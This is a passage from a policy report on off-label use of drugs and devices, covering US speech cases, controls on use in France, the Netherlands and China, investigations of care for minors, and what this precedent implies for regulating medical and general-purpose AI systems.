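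The ruling leaves a company open to prosecution for false, one-sided or incomplete statements. It also doesn't protect conduct other than speech. If a company rewarded doctors with holidays for prescribing a drug off-label, prosecutors could use its truthful statements as evidence of its motive. Amarin had to keep its statements accurate as the science changed. Engelmayer declined to rule on liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises those who cause the government to pay false claims. His decision was preliminary, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

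### Truthful statements that mislead

A company with one favourable trial and two unfavourable ones could describe the favourable trial accurately and leave out the others. *United States v. Caronia* did not test this problem because nobody at trial disputed that Caronia's statements were true. Yet Judge Debra Ann Livingston pointed out in her dissent that he had called Xyrem "a very safe drug". The drug's label warned of serious risks.

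There is some evidence that such omissions affect prescribing. Chansky, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, interviewed 35 cancer specialists and 35 primary care doctors. Of the 63 who prescribed off-label, about two-thirds had never seen data against an off-label use. The researchers showed the doctors a short report on an unapproved use of a skin cream, along with three versions of a disclosure. When the disclosure summarised an unfavourable study, most doctors said they would be unlikely or less likely to prescribe the cream for that use. A vague warning that other results "may not support" the conclusion confused them. The sample was small and came from paid research panels, and what the doctors said they would do may differ from what they do in practice.

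Defenders of company speech reply that misleading omissions are already punishable and that disclosure can correct them. The interviews partly support this view, since doctors were unaware of unfavourable data even though the FDA already restricted promotion. The FDA's 2025 guidance recommends but does not require that companies disclose conflicting conclusions from other sound studies. Requiring companies to summarise those studies might do more to inform doctors.

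But to enforce such a duty, someone outside the company would have to know what it has left out. In *Amarin*, the FDA had reviewed the ANCHOR results and knew of the contrary trials. Engelmayer called the drug's regulatory history unusual and said it made it realistic to judge truthfulness early. The disclosure remedy is weakest for the many off-label uses where no regulator has examined the evidence and an unfavourable trial may be unpublished.

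### Speech as evidence of intent

Livingston argued that the government had punished Caronia for conspiring to ship a drug for uses that its label did not explain, and had used his words only as evidence of his intent. Courts allow speech to be used this way in other cases, such as when an employer's own words prove that it refused to promote a worker because of her sex, which is illegal, rather than her attitude, which is not. The laws in *Western States* and *Sorrell* were different, in her view, because a pharmacy or drug company could break them by advertising or marketing alone. Caronia could not have been convicted, whatever he said, if the jury had doubted that he and Orphan meant to sell the drug.

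She also thought the majority's reasoning would apply to far more than approved drugs. A hardware shop may sell turpentine, and a customer may lawfully take it as a painkiller. If sellers may promote any lawful use, a turpentine company could advertise its product as a medicine as long as nobody could prove the claim false. That would greatly weaken the legal definition of a drug, which depends on intended use.

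The majority limited its holding to FDA-approved drugs, which excludes turpentine, but Livingston argued that its reasoning had no such limit. Engelmayer answered by separating the intent behind an offence from the act itself. Truthful speech may prove intent, but prosecutors must also prove some other wrongful act.

That answer doesn't settle whether supplying a drug for a use that a doctor may lawfully choose can be a guilty purpose. Livingston would say that the criminal act is the shipment. Her opponents would say that shipping an approved drug is lawful, so the salesman's words turn it into a crime. She conceded that without those words the jury would probably not have found unlawful intent. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. In *Facteau*, the First Circuit allowed truthful promotion as evidence, but prosecutors there also had the product's design and internal plans.

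### The incentive to run trials

Livingston's other main objection, which the FDA shares, was that letting companies promote off-label uses freely would remove their reason to seek approval for further uses. She added that the FDA would find even the first application harder to judge, because it could no longer weigh a drug's risks against the benefits of a specific use.

The defenders have a strong reply for drugs whose patents have expired, because companies have little reason to run new trials of them even with the ban in force. Direct rewards may not change that. The EU offers a year of data exclusivity for a new use of a well-established drug, but Verbaanderd and colleagues report that no centrally approved product had received it by June 2017.

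The reply is weaker for drugs still under patent. *Amarin* shows that a company may have other reasons to seek approval, since Medicare might not pay for the unapproved use. While it fought for the right to speak, Amarin was running REDUCE-IT, a large trial of whether Vascepa prevents cardiovascular events. But it had started the trial while the restriction on promotion was in force, and the FDA had made substantial enrolment a condition of reviewing its application. Amarin said this requirement cost it more than $100 million. The case therefore doesn't show whether Amarin would have started the trial if it had been free to promote the use from the beginning.

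### Limits on speech and limits on supply

A government that limits how a product is used by regulating what the seller says has to defend that limit under the First Amendment. A limit on who may supply a product, or how much they may supply, mostly regulates conduct, so it largely avoids that challenge. *Caronia* involved both kinds of limit. The court narrowed the restriction on promoting Xyrem, but its reasoning did not threaten the rule that only one pharmacy could distribute the drug.

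Banning a use can also make it easier to defend restrictions on speech about it, because *Central Hudson* protects only speech about lawful activity. Chin gave human growth hormone as an example of a drug whose off-label use Congress had prohibited. His holding covers only drugs without such a prohibition.

These limits also have drawbacks. Livingston warned that a cap on off-label prescriptions would require data from countless doctors and patients, and could deny some patients effective treatment while others still received dangerous drugs. She called a general ban on off-label prescribing an unprecedented intrusion into medicine. Controls on use can also fail in court, as the FDA's first ban on electric shock devices did. Congress fixed that problem by amending the statute, but it cannot use an ordinary law to rescue a speech restriction that courts hold violates the First Amendment.

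## The case for controlling the use itself

An unproven use can spread without any help from sellers, and it is then just as risky for patients as if a sales representative had suggested it. Rules about what sellers may say don't address this, so some legal scholars and doctors want controls on prescribing as well. They mostly want doctors to record off-label use, tell patients about it and justify it when the evidence is weak, and few of them would ban it altogether.

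### Proposals for the United States

In *Evidence and Extrapolation* (2014), law professors Ryan Abbott and Ian Ayres set out one of the fullest schemes for controlling off-label use. It begins by collecting information on what drugs are prescribed for. A US prescription usually names the drug and the dose but not the condition, so a pharmacist who fills one for gabapentin can't tell whether the patient has epilepsy or hot flashes. Abbott and Ayres would have companies report off-label use to the FDA every year and would add diagnosis codes to side-effect reports and Medicare claims. For drugs the FDA selected, doctors would also write the diagnosis on the prescription.

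The FDA would then order more trials of drugs already on sale and sort their uses into tiers by strength of evidence. Public insurers could be slower to pay for low-tier uses, and a court could consider the tier when an injured patient sued.

Emily Largent, Franklin Miller and Steven Pearson proposed a similar grading for doctors in *Going Off-label Without Venturing Off-course* (2009). They class off-label uses as supported, suppositional or investigational, and want more scrutiny as the evidence gets weaker. The law professor Margaret Johns argued in 2007 for mandatory consent, which would require doctors to disclose that a use is off-label and any conflicts of interest they have. Such a rule would help patients like those who told the FDA in 2016 that they had not known their treatment was unapproved.

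Registries would go further by recording who receives a drug for an unapproved use and what happens to them. A registry can reveal a rare side effect that no single doctor would notice. It is much worse at showing whether the drug works, because it usually has no comparison group.

The majority in *Caronia* wanted fewer limits on what companies say, and suggested safety tiers and caps on off-label prescriptions as alternatives. Controls on use can therefore appeal to people who disagree about whether to limit promotion.

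### France after Mediator

The French company Servier sold the drug Mediator (benfluorex) from 1976 to 2009. Its label eventually covered overweight people with diabetes, but doctors also prescribed it widely to people who only wanted to lose weight. The drug can damage heart valves, and estimates of the deaths it caused in France range from about 500 to 2,000. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter. It also convicted the French medicines agency, which had left the drug on sale for years after the first warnings.

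The Mediator case only partly supports controlling use. Stricter prescribing would have exposed fewer people to the risk of valve damage, but patients who took the drug for diabetes, its labelled use, faced the same risk.

In December 2011, France changed its law so that doctors could prescribe a drug outside its approved terms only if no suitable approved alternative existed. In addition, either the medicines agency must have issued a temporary recommendation for the use, or the doctor had to judge the drug indispensable based on the scientific data. The doctor also had to inform the patient, give reasons in the medical file and write on the prescription that the use was outside the drug's authorisation.

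*Off-Label Medication* (Rusz, Ősz and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency decided on a temporary recommendation. It considered the available alternatives, the scientific evidence, the drug's safety, and how severe and common the disease was. It then asked the manufacturer for all the information the company had about the use. Doctors who relied on a recommendation followed a monitoring protocol, so the agency learned more about the use as it continued. A report for the European Commission called the system a good initiative. France replaced the recommendations in 2021 with a similar scheme for "compassionate" prescribing.

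Compliance with the monitoring was poor in the best-known case, that of baclofen, a muscle relaxant that many French doctors were giving to people dependent on alcohol. The agency issued a recommendation for that use in 2014 and asked doctors to enter their patients in an online register, but doctors entered only a minority of them. The law also let doctors bypass the agency if they considered a drug indispensable.

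### The Dutch protocol rule

The Netherlands relies mainly on the medical profession to control off-label prescribing. Under article 68 of its Medicines Act, a doctor may prescribe a drug for an unapproved indication only if the profession has developed a protocol or standard for that use. A paediatrician who follows a recognised guideline, for example, needs no official's permission. If a protocol is still being developed, the doctor must consult the pharmacist.

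Little evidence has been published on how often Dutch doctors comply. Pharmacists can question an unsupported use only if they know the diagnosis. Since 2012 Dutch doctors have had to state the reason for a prescription, but only for a limited list of drugs. Elsewhere in Europe, Rusz and colleagues list Italy, Spain and Germany among the countries with specific measures on off-label use, and Austria, Belgium and Denmark among those with none.

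### China's Physician Law

China adopted the most demanding of the three regimes in August 2021. Article 29 of its Physician Law allows off-label use if four conditions are met:

- no effective or better treatment is available;
- evidence-based medicine supports the use;
- the patient gives informed consent;
- the hospital has reviewed and approved the use internally.

*Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* (Liang and Cai, 2025) collects 28 surveys of practice published since that law. Off-label use is still routine. In one survey all 146 hospitals reported some, and the share of prescriptions or medical orders that were off-label ranged from about 2% to 86% across departments and institutions.

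Many hospitals had not set up the procedures the law requires. In a survey of 415 hospitals in Guizhou province, 63% required consent for off-label use and 48% had an internal review procedure. Among the province's large tertiary hospitals, the figures were 75% and 84%. These percentages count hospitals with a rule, so they may overstate how often a patient gives consent or a committee reviews a case.

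Researchers compared one maternity hospital's obstetric prescriptions from the first half of 2021 with those from the first half of 2022. Off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% among inpatients, and from 8.3% to 2.5% among outpatients. That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single hospital with no comparison group, and the law took effect only in March 2022, partway through the second period. Other departments did much worse after the law. In an obstetrics and gynaecology department in another city, 62% of off-label use lacked sufficient evidence.

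Liang and Cai also found 46 relevant court judgments from 2014 to 2024, 41 of which held hospitals liable. The reason was weak evidence in 15 cases, faulty consent in 11 and missing internal review in three. The other 12 judgments did not specify which requirement the hospital had broken. Only five cases both arose and reached judgment after the law, too few to show whether it changed anything. No judge considered whether a better treatment had been available, and none of the surveys covered this, so the first of the four conditions seems to have had no effect in practice.

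### Banning one use of a device

Regulators can also prohibit a single use. The FDA tried this with the electric shock devices at the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts. It proposed the ban in 2016 and issued it in 2020. This was the third time the FDA had banned a device, after prosthetic hair fibres and powdered gloves, according to RAPS.

The FDA found that the shock devices posed an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, and pointed to behavioural support and medication as alternatives. Only one center was known to use the devices, on 45 to 50 people. Disability Scoop's *FDA Bans Devices Used To Shock Those With Developmental Disabilities* (2020) reported the center's objection that FDA officials had refused to visit or to meet the parents of those affected.

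The appeals court that annulled the ban in July 2021 accepted that the FDA can ban a device, but objected that the agency had banned one use while leaving similar devices on sale for others. The court considered this interference with the practice of medicine. The FDA could therefore ban a device entirely, but could not take the milder step of banning only the use it thought dangerous.

The court declined to reconsider in December 2021, so the center could keep using the devices. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a disability rights group, urged the FDA to write a new rule and argued that the center's devices were very different from those sold for other purposes (Disability Scoop, *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities*, 2021).

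Congress removed the legal obstacle in 2022, and the FDA proposed the ban again in 2024. The Administration for Community Living, a US disability agency, says patients may need time to move gradually to other treatment if the ban becomes final. The public comment period closed in May 2024. The FDA's agenda listed a final rule for May 2026, according to Disability Scoop, but the agency did not issue one that month.

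No ban was in force ten years after the first proposal, even though this should have been one of the easier uses to ban. It took place in one institution, involved about 50 patients and could not be mistaken for any other use. It would be much harder to stop a use that thousands of doctors had adopted and that pharmacists could not tell from an approved one.

### US investigations into care for minors

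Since 2025 the US Department of Justice has used the misbranding law, which normally applies to sellers, to investigate clinics and hospitals. The investigations concern puberty blockers and sex hormones for minors with gender dysphoria, distress over a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity. The FDA has not approved the drugs for that condition. It has approved puberty blockers for children whose puberty starts abnormally early, but those children stop at the usual age of puberty, about when patients with gender dysphoria are taking them.

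Many leading US medical associations regard the treatment as appropriate and medically necessary. More than 20 states have banned or limited it for minors, while other states protect it by law. Health authorities in several other countries have restricted it, citing a lack of evidence.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the department to prioritise investigations of anyone who might be misleading the public about the treatment's long-term effects. In an April memorandum, the attorney general directed misbranding investigations at manufacturers and distributors, the law's usual targets. A second memorandum in June added doctors and hospitals. The same day, the department subpoenaed QueerDoc, an online clinic that prescribes the drugs but does not make or distribute them.

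The Ninth Circuit's *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026) sets out the government's theory. Under the statute, labelling includes written material that accompanies a drug, and the Supreme Court has held that the material need not be physically attached. QueerDoc's website explained how to inject hormones, listed pharmacies and called the effects of puberty blockers "completely reversible". If those pages count as labelling and are false or misleading, the clinic may have misbranded the drugs. The government also suspects false billing, because the website said the clinic usually ordered prescriptions under the diagnosis of "endocrine disorder". It also wants the clinic's correspondence with drug companies, which might show that the companies intended an unapproved use.

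In a parallel case about Rhode Island Hospital, the government concedes that off-label prescribing is not in itself an offence under the drug law. It argues instead that a hospital might have conspired with companies that were misbranding drugs, or misbranded them itself by giving out misleading written material.

Opponents say this erases the distinction between selling a drug and practising medicine. The American Society of Clinical Oncology and Blood Cancer United's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Society of Clinical Oncology* (2026), which 18 other medical and patient groups joined, argues that the theory would criminalise routine care for cancer, multiple sclerosis and many other diseases. None of the groups was founded to provide or advocate for the treatment in dispute. The groups point out that the statute exempts drugs dispensed on a prescription from most misbranding requirements,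 and that Medicare pays for many off-label uses. According to the California Attorney General, a coalition of states that includes California argues that the Constitution leaves regulating medicine to the states. QueerDoc also argues that applying the misbranding law to its website would violate its freedom of speech.

The rulings so far concern what records the government may obtain, and they conflict:

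- **Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.** A judge enforced most of a subpoena but refused three requests for patients' identities and treatment records. He reasoned that the drug law regulates manufacturers' labelling and distribution rather than doctors' clinical decisions, according to JD Supra's *Federal Courts Push Back*.
- **Children's Hospital Colorado.** A magistrate judge recommended in January 2026 that the court throw out the subpoena, as Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Judge Quashes DOJ Gender-Related Care Subpoena* (2026) reports.
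- **QueerDoc.** A trial judge threw out the subpoena in October 2025, finding that its real purpose was to end the treatment. The Ninth Circuit reversed him by two votes to one in August 2026. The majority held that a president may oppose a treatment and direct lawful investigations accordingly. The dissenting judge saw ample evidence of bad faith. The trial court must still decide whether the subpoena asks for too much.
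- **Rhode Island Hospital.** A federal judge in Texas upheld a subpoena, and one in Rhode Island threw it out. The Rhode Island judge accused government lawyers of misrepresenting and withholding information, and later referred them for possible discipline, according to CBS News' *Rhode Island judge refers DOJ lawyers for possible discipline*.
- **Boston Children's Hospital.** A Massachusetts judge threw out this subpoena too. The First Circuit heard arguments in the Boston and Rhode Island cases on 7 October 2026, as Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Keeps Digging for Info About Trans Kids in Blue States* reports in an account openly hostile to the government.
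- **New York hospitals.** A criminal investigation there uses grand jury subpoenas. In August 2026 an appeals court left in place an order that keeps patients' identifying and sensitive health information from the government while it appeals, according to Heyward (2026), in *NYC families get reprieve in fight over trans youths' medical records*.

None of these rulings holds a clinic guilty of misbranding. The Ninth Circuit called QueerDoc's arguments about labelling, free speech and the states' powers premature, and said they might succeed if the government brought a case. The billing theory is less novel. A false diagnosis on an insurance claim could be illegal even if the clinic had never publicly mentioned the drug. In August 2026 the administration referred more than 200 hospitals and clinics for investigation, citing concerns about billing claims, according to The Straits Times' *Trump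 asks DOJ to probe hospitals over trans health coding* (2026).

Some hospitals have stopped the treatment without waiting for the courts. In September 2026 NYU Langone agreed to end it for minors and pay $8.5 million, and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center agreed to do the same and pay $950,000. The Department of Justice's *DOJ Secures Agreements with NYU and UPMC to End Pediatric “Gender-Affirming Care”* (2026) lists four similar agreements with other hospitals. The department presents the agreements as protecting children from dangerous interventions and holding hospitals accountable for fraudulent payments. The two September agreements resolve "potential violations", so they don't establish that the misbranding theory is right, but they show that an investigation can end a use at a large hospital while the law is still unsettled.

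### Delay and interference

The main objection to controlling use is that it delays care and lets officials interfere in decisions between doctor and patient. Someone with an aggressive cancer may not be able to wait for a hospital committee to meet. The label is also a poor guide to which uses need a committee's review. Shea and colleagues found that many well-accepted uses of cancer drugs are off-label, and a rule covering every off-label use would treat these the same as guesses.

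Officials may also use such powers against treatments they oppose for other reasons. Critics see the investigations into care for minors as an example. The government's supporters would answer that elected officials are entitled to act on a disputed treatment for children, and the Ninth Circuit largely agreed.

Defenders of use controls reply that most of their proposals need not delay treatment. Writing a diagnosis on a prescription takes seconds, and a good doctor already discusses a treatment's risks with the patient. Under the Dutch rule, doctors' organisations write the protocols. A country could require advance approval only for uses that are risky and poorly supported by evidence, and let doctors treat emergencies first and report afterwards.

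This reply works well for common diseases, where a protocol is likely to exist. It is weaker for rare diseases, where evidence is limited because there are few patients to study, and those patients may have nothing else to try. Grading uses by evidence alone would put the heaviest burden on these patients. A fair system would also have to account for whether an alternative exists, the condition that Chinese courts and surveys have left out.

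Controlling off-label use also puts patients' privacy at risk. Nobody can measure or control off-label use without a recorded diagnosis, but that record can later reach people the patient never meant to see it. The New York families went to court to keep that kind of information from federal investigators. A law that made doctors record more diagnoses would also need firm limits on who could obtain them.

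## Three views of what the precedent means for AI

Writers on AI regulation have drawn three lessons from drug and device regulation. Some conclude that a regulator can assess an AI system for a stated purpose, much as it assesses a device. Others expect off-label use to be more common with AI systems than with drugs, because a model can usually do more than the task its maker tested. A third group thinks limits on AI could be more effective, because a company that runs a system on its own computers can see what customers ask it to do and refuse some requests.

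### Regulating AI by its purpose

Much of the AI Act of 2024, the European Union's main AI law, depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation establish the purpose, much like the evidence in a US case about intended use. If the purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, the provider must manage the risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and check that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

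Providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a company sells a tool for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, and can foresee that managers will use the scores to choose whom to dismiss, it must assess that risk and warn of it in the instructions, even if it never suggested the use. US law treats a company's knowledge of such uses mainly as evidence of intent.

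The Act also binds users, whereas US law mostly leaves doctors alone. Organisations that use AI systems in their work, known as deployers, must follow the provider's instructions when a system is high-risk. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore have to do the risk management and documentation itself. The chatbot's original provider must normally provide information to help, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That exception gives providers a reason to state a narrow purpose, much as the 510(k) route gives device makers a reason not to claim new uses.

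These rules are largely untried. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for most listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk duties now start in August 2028 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system have applied since 2 August 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time.

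The EU considers capabilities as well as purpose. Its AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A model that can do thousands of things has no single purpose for a regulator to assess.

In the United States, purpose helps decide whether software for doctors is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

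- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it works from medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists treatments for a diabetic patient and shows the guideline behind each one can qualify for the exemption, but a program that reads brain scans cannot. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption depends on how the maker intends doctors to use the software, so the software does not become a device if a doctor accepts every suggestion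 without checking the reasons.

Purpose-based rules make testing possible. A regulator can test whether a system ranks job applicants fairly or finds bleeding on a scan, but not whether it works in general. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a meeting of specialists in drug regulation and AI, concludes that this is why the FDA's methods transfer best to finished applications. MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs* reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie have proposed labels for AI systems in health care that would state approved uses and possible side effects. Such a label would show a hospital what the developer had tested, but it might not prevent other uses, since drugs already carry similar labels and doctors still often prescribe them off-label.

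### Abilities beyond the approved task

Robert Kim, a fellow in law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks AI devices are especially prone to off-label use. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) gives the example of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke. The FDA cleared this software to look for signs of a blocked artery or bleeding in brain images and notify a doctor, who can then read the urgent cases first. It does not mark the image or offer an analysis. But a model that can pick out likely strokes has learned much of what it would need to diagnose them. If doctors notice that the alerts are usually right, they may start treating an alert as a diagnosis, and this use could become standard care before anyone has studied it.

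Such a shift would change the consequences of the software's errors, even if its error rate stayed the same. Suppose 100 patients have had a stroke and the software misses ten of them. If doctors use it only to decide which scans to read first, they will still read those ten scans, though perhaps later than they should. If they take the absence of an alert as an all-clear, they may send some of those patients home.

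Kim describes this as a possibility and gives no example. He cites research in which AI recommendations strengthened doctors' correct decisions but made their wrong ones much worse. He also notes the suggestion that doctors may follow the software because they fear being sued if they overrule it. These points make over-reliance plausible but don't show how common it is.

Kim's other concern is that the evidence is weak even for approved uses. Of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices he counts, 1,195 reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and a 2024 study found that only 3% disclosed a clinical trial. A 2022 review of AI systems for reading medical images found that 70 of 86 were less accurate on data from outside their development datasets, a few by more than 20%. If accuracy can fall that far when a system does the same task with new data, a hospital has little reason to assume it will do well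 on a new task. Kim goes too far when he writes that 510(k) clearance involves no testing requirements, since he also explains that reviewers may ask for clinical or scientific data when they think it necessary.

Rachel Davis focuses more on the doctor in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). She argues that the training doctors rely on when they prescribe a drug off-label does not extend to AI. A doctor may know little about the patients whose records were used to train a model, and often nobody can explain how the model reached its answer. If most of those patients were white, the model may do worse for others with no visible sign. Davis faults the FDA for ignoring off-label use of AI devices and for relying on nonbinding guidance. She wants formal FDA rules, a role for the Federal Trade Commission, and state and private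 regulation.

The practice-of-medicine exemption would limit formal FDA rules because it lets doctors use cleared AI software for unapproved purposes, just as it does with catheters. The FDA could place duties on the software's maker, but states would have to regulate the doctors.

#### Testing a new use

In 2024, Meera Krishnamoorthy, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens proposed a way for hospitals to judge whether it is reasonable to use a model outside its label, in *Nature Medicine*. According to Kim's summary, they distinguish two kinds of support for an off-label use. Empirical support comes from trying the model in the new setting on enough cases to measure how well it works. Mechanistic support comes from reasoning about how the new use differs from the approved one, which requires understanding how the model reaches its decisions.

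Suppose the FDA has cleared a model to find pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays, and a hospital wants to use it for teenagers. The hospital could get empirical support by running the model on a few thousand teenagers' X-rays with known diagnoses and counting the errors. It could get mechanistic support by checking whether the signs of pneumonia that the model uses look the same in teenagers as in adults. If nobody knows which signs the model uses, the hospital has to rely on testing.

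Kim thinks the distinction helps diagnose the problem but does little to solve it. He uses it to explain why device regulation suits catheters better than AI. A doctor who wants to put a catheter in a different vein can compare its width and flow rate with what the vein allows. A drug's effects are much harder to work out from its chemistry, so people have to test it. In Kim's view, AI models are like drugs in this respect, but regulators review them like catheters. He adds that testing a model on stored cases would not be enough, because only trials in clinics can show how doctors use it.

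The criticism of the three researchers is fair. Their scheme helps a careful hospital grade the evidence, but it doesn't make anyone collect it, and it can't stop a hospital that hasn't collected it from going ahead. But Kim's own account of drugs is too generous. He suggests that off-label use causes less harm than one might expect because doctors rely on empirical evidence for drugs, yet many off-label prescriptions have little evidence behind them. One of his examples is a doctor who gave Adderall, a drug for attention deficit disorder, to about 800 children to make them lose weight.

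#### Proposals for reform

Kim's smallest reform would let a maker claim that an AI device is equivalent to an older one only if the new device performed at least as well on recent data that the maker had not used in training. He would also let the FDA refuse 510(k) clearance because of uses the maker had not proposed, when a device can plainly do more than its label covers. This new power would be broad, because almost any capable model can do something its maker hasn't tested. The FDA would need a way to separate likely and dangerous uses from merely possible ones.

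He also considers regulating medical AI as a drug, or creating a new FDA centre for it. Treating it as a drug would bring clinical trials, but it would not end off-label use, because doctors have much the same freedom with drugs as with devices.

Others who expect off-label use of AI would rather manage it than forbid it. In a review of AI for medical imaging, Whitney and colleagues warn that a complete ban could deprive patients of benefits. They favour sharing responsibility among developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients. Respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, disagreed about whether clinicians should use AI only for its designed purpose. Some feared that such a rule would stifle innovation, while others thought the designed use was the one most likely to have been tested. Even those who wanted flexibility accepted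 that off-label use was risky.

### Control by the company that runs the system

Unlike a drug company, which can't track a pill after it leaves the factory, a company that hosts an AI system receives every request. It can record them, use a second model to check whether each one fits the permitted use, refuse those that don't, and close the accounts of customers who keep sending them. It can also tighten a limit for every customer at once without a recall.

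In *Structured Access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers should offer powerful models through controlled online services instead of releasing them to run on other people's computers. Developers could then restrict how people use a model and prevent them from altering it to get round the restrictions. Shevlane was concerned with dangerous uses rather than merely untested ones, but developers could apply the same controls to both.

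*Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations* (2024) examines a medical question-answering model, gives examples of potentially harmful answers, and discusses guardrails that would keep generative models strictly to product labels. These guardrails would restrict what a model recommends about drugs, which is easier than restricting what people use the model for. A developer can compare an answer about a drug with the drug's label, but to tell whether a customer is using the AI system itself off-label, the developer also has to know what the customer does with the answer.

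Hosting helps a provider enforce limits most when a new use changes what the customer submits, and much less when the customer only relies on the answer in a new way. For example, if a hospital submits a child's scan to the stroke software, which the FDA cleared for adults, the file may include the patient's age, and the software can reject it. But if a doctor treats an alert as a diagnosis, the provider receives the same scan and sends the same alert as it would for the cleared use.

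Hosting also doesn't help with models that people download and run themselves. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell point out that checking whether deployers follow the rules is particularly hard when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They mention research on models that resist modification but consider it unclear how much this will help.

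A provider also needs a reason to enforce the limit. Acclarent had little reason to, because its sinus device sold mainly for an unapproved use. An AI company that charges for each request would likewise lose revenue whenever it refused one. It might still refuse if it feared lawsuits, bad publicity or a regulator.

A government that tried to make American companies block certain uses of AI could face the same kind of First Amendment challenge as the FDA has. The AI Now Institute notes that a developer's choice of which prompts to block resembles a social media company's choice of which posts to remove. Courts may treat such choices as protected editorial decisions. Companies can still block uses voluntarily.

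### Whether FDA-style approval would fit

Several politicians and AI company executives have called for an "FDA for AI". Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine what that would take. They use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator can block it based on the results.

Approval regulation works for drugs, according to Carpenter and Ezell, because regulators can identify the product and the company, observe the trials and measure the most likely harms. Doctors know how to look for liver damage, for example, and statisticians can estimate how often a drug causes it. The most advanced AI models fit these conditions poorly. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and it is hard to say when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval.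 Nobody has comparable ways of estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but they don't rule it out, and drug regulation itself took most of a century to develop.

They explain what constrains the use of drugs after approval, though they do not discuss off-label use itself. Doctors are licensed, and injured patients can sue. Comparable institutions for AI are at an early stage. An office worker who asks a chatbot to assess a tenant's finances has no equivalent training and no licence to lose. The employer may also lack the expertise, money and access to the developer's confidential information needed to test the system properly.

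Companies may also fail to fill the gaps after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

The AI Now Institute asked its specialists whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. Many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review could work for particular applications but may be unworkable for general-purpose models, because nobody knows the full range of their uses in advance. At a minimum, the institute would require developers of those models to document them, including their training data, so that others can test the applications built on them.

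The institute doesn't discuss off-label use either, but it observes that makers of general-purpose systems are less likely to make specific claims that a regulator could test. An AI company can sell a general assistant and leave customers to find uses for it, so a limit based on the seller's claims may have little to restrict. The institute also points out that doctors and insurers provide a second check after the FDA, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug it has approved. AI has few such intermediaries, and the person who bears the risk is often not the one who chose the system. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that the employer used an AI system.

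### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- **How much use falls outside the stated purpose?** Purpose-based rules can tolerate a little leakage but not a great deal.
- **How much worse do systems perform on untested uses?** Kim's argument is strongest if performance falls sharply and users don't notice. If a model does nearly as well on neighbouring tasks, leakage matters less.
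- **Does what the seller says affect what users do?** If people discover a model's abilities by trying it, rules about instructions and advertising will have less effect than they might for drugs.
- **Can the provider recognise an unapproved use?** The case for control through hosting depends on how often the request itself reveals the use, and on how easily users can disguise it.
- **Will providers enforce limits that cost them money?** Hosting gives a company the means to refuse a paying customer, but not the motive.
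- **How much use takes place on systems that the provider hosts?** The more people run models on their own computers, the less any provider can observe or block.

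## How much use escapes the label, and what harm follows

The usual estimate is that about one in five US prescriptions is off-label. It comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which covered the 100 most-used drugs of 2001 and 60 other common drugs chosen at random. The data came from a commercial survey in which 3,500 doctors reported their patients' diagnoses and the care they gave on two consecutive working days each quarter.

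The researchers checked whether each drug was approved for the diagnosis it was paired with. They looked up the off-label uses in a national drug compendium and counted a use as supported if the compendium listed at least good evidence for it from controlled trials or rigorous clinical observation.

### Prescription drugs

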